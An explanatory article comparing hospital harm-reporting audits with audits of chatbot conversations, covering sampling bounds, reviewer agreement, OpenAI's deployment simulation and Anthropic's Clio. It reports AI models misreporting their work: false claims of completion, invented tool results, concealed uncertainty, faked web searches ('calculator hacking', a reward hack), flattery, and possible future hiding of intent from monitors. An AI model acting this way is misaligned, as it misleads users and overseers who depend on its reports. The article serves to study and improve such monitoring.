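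Finally, the auditors told the hospital about each harm and asked whether staff had reported it. Hospitals answered about 293 harms and had reports for 40 of them, so coverage was 13.7%, with a plausible range of 10% to 18%. The true figure may be a little higher, since hospitals could have lost track of some reports in the two years before the auditors asked.

Staff were no better at reporting serious harm. They reported only two of the 18 events that caused permanent disability or death. The unreported events included four fatal bleeds in patients on blood-thinning drugs.

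Of the 40 reported harms behind the 14% figure, 16 were found through routine procedures such as skin assessments and blood-culture screening. Staff noticed the other 24, or 8% of all 293 harms, while caring for the patient. The 8% is the fairer figure to compare with chat users, who have no such routine checks.

Staff reports captured a larger share of the types of harm than of the individual cases. The auditors sorted the harms into 48 types, and staff had reported at least one case of 21 of them. Staff reported all five falls that caused an injury but none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much fluid through a drip.

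### The Global Trigger Tool

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) found even lower coverage at three large American hospitals with strong safety programmes. The Global Trigger Tool is a quick method of reviewing patient records. Nurses or pharmacists look for triggers, clues such as an abnormal lab result or the use of an antidote. When they find one, they check whether the patient was harmed, and a physician must approve their conclusion.

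Four such reviewers and two physicians applied the method to the records of 795 randomly selected adult patients from October 2004 and found 354 harms. An automated screen of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four, or 1% of the 393 total. The three counts add up to 393, so each harm is counted under only one method. If the researchers credited harms found by more than one method to the trigger tool, staff may have reported more than four.

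At one of the hospitals, a physician-led team checked the methods against each patient's full records. The trigger tool identified 94.9% of the patients who were harmed, and voluntary reports identified none. All the researchers had ties to the institute that developed the tool, and the institute partly funded the study, so the 94.9% figure needs independent confirmation. But bias in favour of the tool wouldn't explain why staff reported so little.

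The gap between 1% and 14% may come partly from what counts as a report. Eleven of the 40 reports in the national audit were entries in specialised departmental systems, such as infection logs. Without them, coverage in that audit would fall from 14% to 10% (29/293).

### Why staff didn't report

The auditors asked hospital administrators to explain each unreported harm. According to the administrators, staff probably didn't see 62% of all harms as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but hadn't reported this time. (These are the administrators' judgements; the auditors didn't ask the staff themselves.)

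Harms that staff reported, or would normally have reported, made up 38% of the total. Staff reported 36% of those, so

0.38 × 0.36 = 0.137

If staff had reported every harm of the kinds they normally report, coverage would have risen only to 38%. Most of the missed harms went unreported because staff didn't recognise them as harms they should report. The made-up example for chat users in the first section used 0.3 for noticing and 0.05 for reporting. If those values are roughly right, hospital staff do better than chat users mainly because they report much more of what they recognise.

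For the 25%, administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would file the report. The 62% includes cases in which nobody could have recognised the harm in time, because symptoms appeared only after the patient had gone home. In other cases, staff may have seen a complication but considered it an expected side effect, or thought a report was necessary only if someone had made a mistake.

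Because of this last group, one could object that the audit partly measured a disagreement about definitions. The auditors counted harm from medical care even when nobody had made an error. In a later sample, they judged that better care could have prevented 43% of harms. Even on the most generous reading, in which that share also applied in 2008 and all 40 reports concerned preventable harms, staff reported only about 32% of the preventable ones.

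An audit of approval gaming would face the same objection. A user may notice that a chatbot's praise is excessive but not report it because "chatbots talk like that". Whether this counts as a miss depends on whether the developer wants to know what users notice or what they report.

### The audit ten years later

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025) repeats the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. According to a companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), reviewers found 299 harm events among 770 patients, and hospitals responded about 266 of them. Hospitals had captured 94 of those 266, or 35%. They had missed 49%, and the remaining 16% were unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.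 Hospitals therefore captured between 35% and 51% of these events.

The new figure is much higher than 14%, but it includes harms captured by any surveillance system. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals most often found the captured harms by reviewing medical records (54%) or through real-time patient monitoring (40%). So the increase may have come largely from hospitals searching for harm rather than from staff getting better at reporting it. A chatbot developer could similarly catch more problems by searching its logs, even if users complained no more than before.

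Failure to recognise harm was still the main problem. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* says that staff hadn't considered 46% of the missed events to be harm and couldn't distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease. Only 8% were events that staff said their systems should have captured. Severe harms were again no more likely than temporary ones to appear in the hospitals' systems.

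Hospitals often did not act on the harms they captured. The auditors had enough information to follow up 48 of the 94 captured harms. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those 48 and made improvements after 11. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 to outside bodies, but they reported only five. One unreported case was a death that the reviewers attributed to a five-day delay in surgery. Still, in these audits, more harms went unaddressed because nobody filed an incident report than because hospitals failed to act on one.

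### What a clean sample can rule out

Auditors sometimes find no cases at all. Suppose they read *n* randomly selected records, and the true rate of the problem is *r*. The chance of finding nothing is

(1 − *r*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*rn*)

If the true rate is *r*, the chance that auditors find no cases in *n* records is about 5% when *rn* = 3. If the rate were above 3/*n*, they would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a case, so 3/*n* is the usual upper bound when they find none. For 3,000 records with no cases, the bound is about 0.1%.

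That is weak reassurance for a popular chatbot, because a service with a million conversations a day could have 1,000 bad ones daily at a rate of 0.1%. If severe cases occur in 0.076% of Claude conversations, as Sharma and colleagues estimate, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 10% chance of containing none.

The same bound applies to coverage. Staff reported none of the 24 cases of fluid overload, so their coverage of that harm was probably below 3/24, or 12.5%. They reported all five falls, but five is too few for the approximation. The exact upper bound on the share missed is 45%, so coverage of falls could have been as low as 55%. Visible injuries do go unreported elsewhere. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events* page lists a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls with major injury and hospitalisation among their Medicare residents.

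The bound also holds only if reviewers recognise every case they read. If they recognise only half, 3,000 clean records bound the rate at 0.2%. If they recognise none, no number of clean records can bound the rate.

### Random samples and triggers

Triggers reduce how much reviewers must read to find bad conversations, but they can't replace random sampling for estimating how common those conversations are. Suppose 10,000 conversations include 100 bad ones, and an automated trigger selects 500 conversations that contain 80 of these. Reviewers who read the selected 500 find 80 bad conversations, whereas a random 500 would contain about five. But 16% of the selected conversations are bad, compared with 1% of all conversations, so the selected sample overstates the rate.

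User complaints are the worst possible trigger for estimating coverage, because it then comes out at 100%.

The Inspector General's auditors avoided this by drawing patients at random first and applying the triggers only within that sample. They could then trace every harm they found, whether or not staff had reported it. However, physicians never read the roughly 360 cases that didn't pass the first stage, so the 302 harms are a minimum. To estimate how many harms were missed, physicians could read a random 60 of the 360. If they found no harm, the rate of harm among the 360 would probably be below 3/60, or 5%, which is at most about 18 cases.

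### Why rare problems need large samples

The precision of a coverage estimate depends on how many bad cases the auditors find, and the good ones contribute nothing. If true coverage is *c* and the audit finds *m* bad cases, the standard error is about

√(*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*)

With *c* = 0.137 and *m* = 293, the standard error is two percentage points, which gives a margin of about four points either way. The national audit achieved this precision with only 780 patients because about 27% of them had been harmed at least once.

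Finding 293 cases of a problem that occurs in 0.076% of conversations would take about 386,000 randomly selected conversations. A random sample of 780 would be more likely than not to contain none. Developers who want to audit rare problems therefore need triggers or machine classification to find candidates, and a random check of the conversations those methods leave out.

### When reviewers disagree

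An audit also needs reviewers who agree on what counts as a bad case. In *Performance characteristics of a methodology to quantify adverse events over time*, Sharek, Parry and Goldmann (2011) found satisfactory reliability between hospitals' internal reviewers and external ones using the Global Trigger Tool.

With rare problems, raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 conversations and each flags 20, but only five are on both lists. They agree on those five and on the 965 that neither flagged, so they agree 97% of the time. Two people who each flagged 2% at random would agree 96.08% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

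(0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.23

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so 0.23 is poor.

When reviewers disagree this much, coverage is almost meaningless. If users complained about four of the five conversations that both reviewers flagged and none of the others, coverage would be 4/20 = 20% using either reviewer's list of 20, but 4/5 = 80% counting only the cases both flagged. Reviewers need a written definition and a way to settle disputes before anyone compares their findings with the complaints.

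### Nurses and chat users

Hospital staff are trained observers whose employers tell them to report harm, while chat users have no such training or duty. Several nurses and doctors may also see the same patient over several days, so a harm that one misses can still get reported, but a chatbot's answer usually has one reader. Chat users therefore probably report less than 14% of approval gaming.

On the other hand, a thumbs-down is quicker to give than an incident report and less likely to embarrass a colleague. But Google's developers rarely rated their coding assistant, so convenience evidently isn't enough to get people to give feedback. The 12% coverage in the audit of Meta's chatbot is close to the hospital figure, but most of those complaints were about nonsensical replies, which are more like falls than fluid overload.

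The comparison between hospitals and chatbots is weakest on the evidence available to auditors. A harmed patient's record often contains symptoms, abnormal lab results and notes by staff who treated the harm, even if nobody identified it as harm. The trigger tool depends on such traces. When a chatbot successfully deceives a user, the transcript may show a wrong answer followed by a thank-you. Reviewers then have to check the answer, for instance by running the code, which makes chat traffic harder to audit than hospital records.

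Classen and colleagues point out that researchers who observe care directly find more harm than those who read hospital records, because staff don't document everything. Chat transcripts usually leave out even more of what happened after the conversation.

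## Audits of ChatGPT conversations

Despite those gaps, OpenAI audits chat transcripts, using language models to do the reading that nurses and physicians do in hospitals. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to estimate how often the models misbehaved, whether or not anyone complained. The researchers also replayed old conversations through newer models to predict how those models would behave after release, which they call deployment simulation.

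### Replaying old conversations through a new model

The method has five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't yet track.
4. The team adds any important discoveries to its list of categories and fixes the instructions for its graders, which are language models that decide whether a reply belongs in a category. The rates the graders find are the forecast.
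5. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the results with the forecast.

Software first removes account identifiers and other identifying details. The conversations come only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out Temporary Chats, employees' chats, conversations with attached files, and anything from ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, or the API (which lets other companies build on the models). They studied only the "Thinking" models in the GPT-5 series.

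These exclusions remove possible cases of approval gaming. Without Codex and the API, the sample lacks much of the traffic in which a coding agent might falsely claim to have finished a job. It also lacks conversations in which a user uploads a contract and gets a confident misreading of it.

The team separately tested the method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. An unreleased model could damage live systems, so another language model simulated the results of its commands. When the simulating model had enough background material, such as a copy of the code, a third model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

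Replay also makes tests harder for a model to detect, which matters if the model behaves better when it detects one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of traditional test material.

### What the graders count

The graders sort misbehaviour into 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content and sensitive conversations, such as hate speech and emotional reliance. Most of the other nine concern some form of dishonesty, and several fit the definition of approval gaming:

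| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| False claims of completion | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| False claims of working in the background | 16 | 12 | 8 |

The four most common categories add up to about 1% of GPT-5.4's replies, or less if some replies belong in more than one.

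This count covers only some approval gaming. The list has no category for flattery, which users caught in April 2025. A fabricated fact counts only if the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, indicates that the information is false. Honest mistakes therefore don't count, although they leave the user just as badly informed. But the graders can catch some dishonesty that users can't see, because OpenAI doesn't publish the raw chain of thought.

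### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcome data until the next day.

Some forecasts were accurate. Misstated or invented tool results became three times as common, and the forecast was off by 4%. Other forecasts were wrong. The team expected fabricated facts to become half as common, but they became more common. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as predicted.

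Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. When a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The simulation was closer than a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 in 11 of the 20 categories, and the registered statistical test found no overall advantage. It did better on the categories that changed substantially, where it was closer in eight of 11. A developer could therefore use the simulation to warn of large changes, but shouldn't put much trust in any single number.

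To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but in the worst categories the simulated rates were far off. Differences between the simulation and the real product caused more of the large errors than changes in what users asked did. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main cause was a different system for generating replies, which they have since fixed.

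An accurate forecast doesn't show that the graders catch most of the misbehaviour. Suppose they miss half of all false claims of completion both before and after release. If the true rate is 500 per 100,000 each time, the forecast and the measured rate will both be 250 per 100,000, so the forecast will look perfect despite being half the true rate.

Replay also can't measure user feedback, because no user reads the new replies. The audit of real conversations after release could measure it. That audit covered about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, which at the measured rate would include about 1,800 false claims of completion. OpenAI could check how many of the users who received those claims clicked thumbs-down or complained in their next message. If 5% did, the margin of error would be only about one percentage point either way. Williams and colleagues don't report this comparison, although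 they had most of what they needed for it.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is when the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage. It is also approval gaming if the user gives the model credit for research it didn't do.

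OpenAI reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in these deployments. When the team simulated GPT-5.1's deployment in retrospect, the automated audit found the behaviour, and they conclude that the audit would have found it before release. This is weaker evidence than finding it in advance, and Williams and colleagues themselves call it limited because it is based on a single, relatively common behaviour.

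OpenAI's 2026 publications on deployment simulation don't mention any user reporting calculator hacking, so it isn't clear whether anyone did. Users had little reason to complain if the calculation was right. They did complain that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, those complaints led the company to investigate the model's verbal tics. Anyone reading a reply can notice an overfamiliar tone, but detecting a fake search requires knowing what the model did with its tools.

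Knowing about the behaviour didn't eliminate it. It was much rarer in GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.4 did it about three times as often as GPT-5.2.

Outside researchers could also have found calculator hacking using public data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection whose users got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for sharing their chats. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's new replies about as often as in real use, even though the original conversations were with much older models.

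Still, WildChat forecasts were much less accurate for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents. These are the six in the table above, so public data is least reliable for the forms of approval gaming that OpenAI tracks. Outsiders also can't read the chain of thought. When the team hid it from the judge, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

### A sample-size problem and an auditing problem

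Deployment simulation largely divides coverage into two problems, Williams and colleagues argue. The first is a sample-size problem: the developer has to simulate enough conversations for the misbehaviour to occur. The second is an auditing problem: the auditor has to recognise it when it does. (Coverage here means the audit's own coverage rather than that of user feedback.) The chance of finding a particular kind of misbehaviour is

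chance that the sample contains enough cases × chance that the auditor then recognises it

In their search for new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the team set a threshold of about 0.003% of replies, or 20 expected cases in 700,000 conversations. A kind of misbehaviour that occurs at exactly this rate has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten new kinds, the chance that at least one reaches the threshold but appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

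That calculation deals with the first factor. For the second, the team assumed that the auditor would recognise any new kind that appeared at least ten times. The audit found no new kinds in GPT-5.4, but there could still be some that the auditor couldn't recognise, and using more computing power to audit a larger sample wouldn't reveal them.

Sample size is still a serious problem for rare faults. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to a study cited in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026). A fault at that limit could therefore occur 13,000 times a day if it affected all traffic equally.

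Users collectively see nearly every reply, so sample size hardly limits them, but they are poor auditors. If one in 10,000 of those 13,000 daily cases led to a report that OpenAI understood, the company could expect to learn of the fault within about a day. User feedback can therefore be better than a large audit at discovering rare, visible faults, while the audit is better at discovering common faults that users can't see.

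### Searching conversations in which the mood worsens

OpenAI has also used people's reactions to direct its audits. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how language models, which she calls AI judges, searched for conversations in which the user's sentiment deteriorated and assessed whether something ChatGPT had done might be responsible. The judges didn't need a list of faults to look for. They then grouped the problems to find common themes.

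In one case, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and gave delivery times it could not meet. The user waited for hours, growing increasingly frustrated, before ChatGPT admitted that it couldn't do the work. In another, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data without making clear whether to delete cells or whole rows. ChatGPT's macro deleted whole rows, and after running it the user reported that all their data was gone. Sheahan notes that an auditor would have struggled to detect this fault without the user's report.

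Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. Sheahan doesn't state in her article what she compared these conversations with or what share of all traffic they made up, and we need both to calculate coverage.

Suppose that she compared them with all other conversations. Let *d* be the share of conversations in which sentiment worsens, and let *r* be the rate of violations in the rest. The rate in the worsening conversations is then 2*r*, so the share of all violations that they contain is

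2*rd* / (2*rd* + *r*(1 − *d*)) = 2*d* / (1 + *d*)

If *d* is 5%, this comes to 0.10/1.05, or 9.5%. Even if the judges recognised every violation they read, they would miss more than 90% of violations by searching only these conversations. With *d* at 20%, coverage could reach 33%, but the judges would have to read a fifth of all traffic. (If the comparison was with the average of all conversations instead, the formula is simply 2*d*, which makes little difference when *d* is small.)

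The 5% is an assumption, but coverage would also be low at similar values. A twofold difference in violation rates is too small for a search of so little traffic to catch most violations. For 5% of conversations to contain half of all violations, their violation rate would have to be 19 times the rate elsewhere.

For approval gaming, the difference is probably less than twofold, because a successful case leaves the user satisfied. If cases were half as common in worsening conversations as in the rest, the 5% of traffic that worsens would contain only 2.6% of them, and the judges would find more by reading the same number of conversations at random.

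The search is better suited to type discovery, where a few clear examples may be enough. It also correctly identified differences between models, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. But people had already discussed these on social media, so we can't infer from this how well the search finds unknown problems.

### How often users voice dissatisfaction

An explicit complaint is easier to interpret than a change of mood. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) searched 108 conversations for feedback, checking every user message after the first. Of these conversations, 34 came from WildChat and 74 from LMSYS, a collection of chats from a website where people compare chatbots.

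| User's message | WildChat: messages with feedback | LMSYS: messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 30 of 34 (88%) | 43 of 74 (58%) |
| Third | 24 of 30 (80%) | 26 of 32 (81%) |
| Fourth | 26 of 29 (90%) | 13 of 17 (76%) |
| Fifth or later | 85 of 86 (99%) | 24 of 25 (96%) |

Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare. But the researchers defined negative feedback broadly, counting rephrased requests and requests for more information. Someone who asks for a label on a chart's axis may be developing an idea rather than reporting a fault. When 99% of late messages count as feedback, a developer can't use its presence to tell bad replies from good ones.

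The sample also over-represents talkative users, because it includes only conversations with at least two user messages and its LMSYS conversations came from an earlier dataset built to study feedback. In the WildChat conversations that Potts and Sudhof analysed, 63% had only one user message, so those users said nothing about the reply.

Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English WildChat conversations, and it found failures in 62,557 of them. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% were visible and 9% were mixed, so users showed some dissatisfaction in at most 21%. Among failed conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share dropped to 50%.

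A user who never replies may still have noticed the failure, so the 21% depends on both how often users notice failures and how often they say so. Some of the failures may also have been misclassified. The most common pattern was "the walkaway", in which the user leaves abruptly without explanation, but satisfied users also leave without explanation. Another common pattern is closer to approval gaming: the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. This pattern alone was more common than all visible failures combined. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and can often spot mistakes.

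Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers and could complain about them.

Even when users voice dissatisfaction, an automated search may miss it. GPT-4o-mini, which Liu and colleagues used to detect feedback, found only 36% of the feedback that human annotators had marked in full conversations. A current model would probably do better. But if half of the failures in longer conversations draw some sign of dissatisfaction, as Potts and Sudhof's labels suggest, a search that finds 36% of those signs would alert the developer to only 18% of the failures.

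### Faults that users see and machine judges miss

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) reports evidence that users also notice faults that language models overlook. The researchers had a model revise each flawed answer twice, once with feedback about the fault and once without. They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the better revision, without telling it about the feedback.

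There were two sets of flawed answers. In the first, a model planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions. For example, it removed the condition from a database command, so that the command deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. The model also wrote the feedback on these answers. The second set contained 1,000 answers from real conversations in which users had given negative feedback.

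The most informative cases are those in which only the revision made with feedback fixed the fault, because a good judge should then prefer it. The team tried this with a stronger and a weaker model writing the revisions:

| Source of the flawed answers | Judge preferred the fix, stronger reviser | Judge preferred the fix, weaker reviser |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, feedback written by a model | 55% | 81% |
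| Real conversations, feedback from users | 34% | 54% |

When the judge compared an original answer with a corrupted copy that was otherwise nearly identical, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. But revisions differ in many other ways, and the judge often preferred an answer that still contained the error because its style was better.

Still, the 34% doesn't measure how many faults machine auditors catch, because the judge was choosing the better answer overall, not searching one answer for errors, and a tie counted against it. The labels for the real conversations are also unreliable. A language model decided which revisions had fixed the fault, and its agreement with human annotators was poor, with a kappa of 0.24. On planted errors the kappa was 0.81, but no real users wrote that feedback. Users plausibly notice things judges miss, and the Excel case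 is a clear example, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

The team also used the stronger reviser to judge the weaker one's attempts to repair planted errors. It picked the successful repair 87.7% of the time for errors it had fixed without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time for errors it had needed feedback to fix. A model is apparently worse at recognising fixes for the kinds of error it can't fix alone, which has direct implications for audits.

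OpenAI used an older model, GPT-5 Thinking, to grade GPT-5.4. The grader may therefore have trouble with the same errors as GPT-5.4, or with errors too subtle for it to recognize. Reading GPT-5.4's chain of thought partly makes up for this, but only while that reasoning reveals what the model is doing. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent.

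Letting the auditor read the user's next message would help with faults like the Excel macro. But a developer who wants to know how many faults users catch also needs an audit that hides this message, so that complaints don't influence the auditor.

### Human checks on the machine auditors

Sheahan compared her AI judges' ratings with human experts' labels on a test set she assembled from real conversations and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Newer judges gave severity scores closer to the experts' and were better at detecting real problems without raising false alarms. The test set contained more bad behaviour than ordinary traffic does, so it can show which judge is best, but not what share of a judge's flags would be wrong in everyday use.

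The graders in the deployment simulation have had less published scrutiny. Williams and colleagues say OpenAI had validated them for earlier system cards, but don't report what share of cases the graders miss.

Potts and Sudhof each reviewed 100 conversations by hand while developing their categories. They found that judging a single conversation properly could take extensive research, so for the final labels they relied on agreement between two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When both models read the transcripts, their kappa on whether and how a conversation had failed was 0.62. It rose to 0.84 when the models read only a summary of warning signs that they and a third model had tagged earlier. But two models reading the same summary will agree more often even if the summary is wrong, so the higher kappa isn't evidence that the labels are more accurate.

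Experts could check OpenAI's graders by reading a random sample of the replies that the graders passed. If they read 3,000 of GPT-5.4's passed replies and found no false claims of completion, the rate among passed replies would probably be below 100 per 100,000. The graders flagged 259 per 100,000, so if those flags were right, the graders would be catching at least 259/359, or 72%, of the false claims. The same sample would be much less useful for calculator hacking, which the graders flagged only 35 times per 100,000. Finding no cases would show only that the graders caught at least 26%, and experts would have to read about 22,000 replies to raise that to 72%.

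## Privacy-preserving analysis of Claude conversations and their ratings

OpenAI's graders examine ChatGPT's replies one at a time. Anthropic has a tool that sorts a large sample of conversations into groups and shows staff a description of each group, so nobody has to read the chats. Anthropic's researchers later used this tool to see how users had rated conversations that might have harmed them.

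### How Clio works

The tool's name is Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with these main steps:

1. A small Claude model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for. It has instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then sorts the conversations into clusters with similar answers.
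3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger Claude model reads 50 answers from the cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a title and a short description.
5. Another model removes clusters whose descriptions still contain private information.

The team estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a developer can afford very large samples.

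Clio can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. In one case, it found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each conversation looked harmless, but the accounts turned out to be automated and working together. Clio could also help detect approval gaming. Someone whose business plan Claude calls brilliant can't see that Claude says the same to everyone else, but a cluster description could show it.

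However, the analyst has to ask about Claude's behaviour, because asking only what the user requested won't show whether Claude flattered the user or invented a test result.

### Testing Clio with planted chats

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had it sort conversations whose topics they already knew. They chose 20 ordinary topics, such as financial planning, and had Claude write 19,476 chats about them in 15 languages. Clio grouped the chats into clusters without seeing the topics, then matched each cluster to the closest topic. It put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On 19,488 chats about 18 harmful topics, such as drug manufacturing, its accuracy was 84%. The team attributes the lower accuracy partly to overlapping topics and partly to Claude being evasive when writing about harmful ones.

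This is a planted-error test of Clio, but the planted topics were easy to find. Each ordinary topic had about 970 chats, or 5% of the set, so the 94% doesn't show how Clio would handle a topic with only five chats. The test also measured whether Clio recognised topics, not whether it recognised dishonest answers. A developer studying approval gaming could hide 200 chats with false claims of completion among 100,000 ordinary ones, then repeat the test with 50, 10 and two, to see when the false claims no longer appear in the cluster descriptions.

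People also checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some of the user's requests. A summary of a long coding session could easily leave out a single false claim too.

The privacy safeguards did well in the team's own tests. About 10% of 5,000 raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

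### What the minimum cluster size hides

Discarding small clusters protects people whose conversations are unusual, but it also hides unusual behaviour by the model. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare patterns. Anthropic hasn't published the minimum cluster size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from tools like Clio, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one too small to keep.

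Suppose the minimum is 50 and Clio processes a million conversations:

| Rate of the behaviour | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case | Chance of at least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 50 | practically 100% | 52% |
| 1 in 25,000 | 40 | practically 100% | 7% |
| 1 in 40,000 | 25 | practically 100% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | practically 0% |

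A behaviour that occurs once in 40,000 conversations would almost certainly appear in the sample but would almost never reach the minimum. With ten million conversations and the same minimum, Clio could show behaviour ten times rarer.

The table is optimistic because it assumes all the cases end up in a cluster of their own. The sorting method puts every conversation into some cluster, so a few odd ones will probably end up in a larger cluster about something else. If five of a cluster's 500 conversations are odd, the 50 answers the model reads have only a 41% chance of including any from those five. The model also has instructions to write a title that reflects most of the answers, rather than one or two.

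Because Clio requires a minimum number of accounts per cluster, it may also discard a cluster of 200 conversations in which Claude encourages one person's delusion. This matters if approval gaming is concentrated among a few vulnerable users, as it was in Williams and Carroll's simulations.

Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check when it uses Clio for safety investigations. A few authorised staff can then see small clusters and trace them to accounts. This reduces privacy but lets the company look for rare behaviour, although odd conversations can still go unnoticed in larger clusters.

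Clio can also filter conversations before clustering them. For example, an analyst could use a model to check each conversation for the assistant claiming to have done something it hadn't, then cluster only those it flags. Fifty cases would be much easier to find among 2,000 conversations than among a million. But the analyst has to know what to check for, so filtering helps more with counting a known behaviour than with discovering a new one.

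### A formal privacy guarantee

Clio's privacy depends partly on language models following instructions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a system from Google Research with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. It limits how much adding or removing any one conversation can change what the system publishes. If *x* and *x*′ are two sets of conversations that differ by one conversation, then for any set of possible outputs *E*,

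P(output from *x* is in *E*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(output from *x*′ is in *E*) + *δ*

A smaller *ε* means more privacy, and *δ* is a small extra allowance. The strictest version the team tested has a total *ε* of 5. If Urania has a one-in-a-million chance of describing a certain behaviour when no conversation contains it, adding one conversation that does can multiply that chance by at most e^5, or about 148. The chance is then at most about 148 in a million, plus *δ*, so no software with this guarantee can reliably discover a behaviour from a single case.

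Urania adds random noise to the size of each cluster and skips any whose noisy size is below a minimum. It also describes clusters using only keywords from a prepared list, so it would have difficulty describing a behaviour the list has no words for.

The team ran Urania on public chats and counted how many topics it recovered, using topics found by a simplified copy of Clio as the reference:

| Privacy setting | Topics recovered |
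|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 72% |
| Low | 46% |
| Medium | 27% |
| High | 8% |

These figures don't include topics that the simplified Clio missed, so they aren't shares of all topics. The team attributes much of the loss to its clustering algorithm, and a better one might reduce it. The privacy guarantee applies to single conversations, so it protects someone with many conversations less well.

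Language models that compared the two systems' summaries chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases, including 64% at the high-privacy setting, where most topics had disappeared. Each comparison used summaries of individual conversations, so it couldn't reveal which topics were missing.

### Looking for harm in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues used Clio to study what they call disempowerment potential, a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a false belief, decide for the user whether a partner is a good person, or write personal messages that the user sends unchanged.

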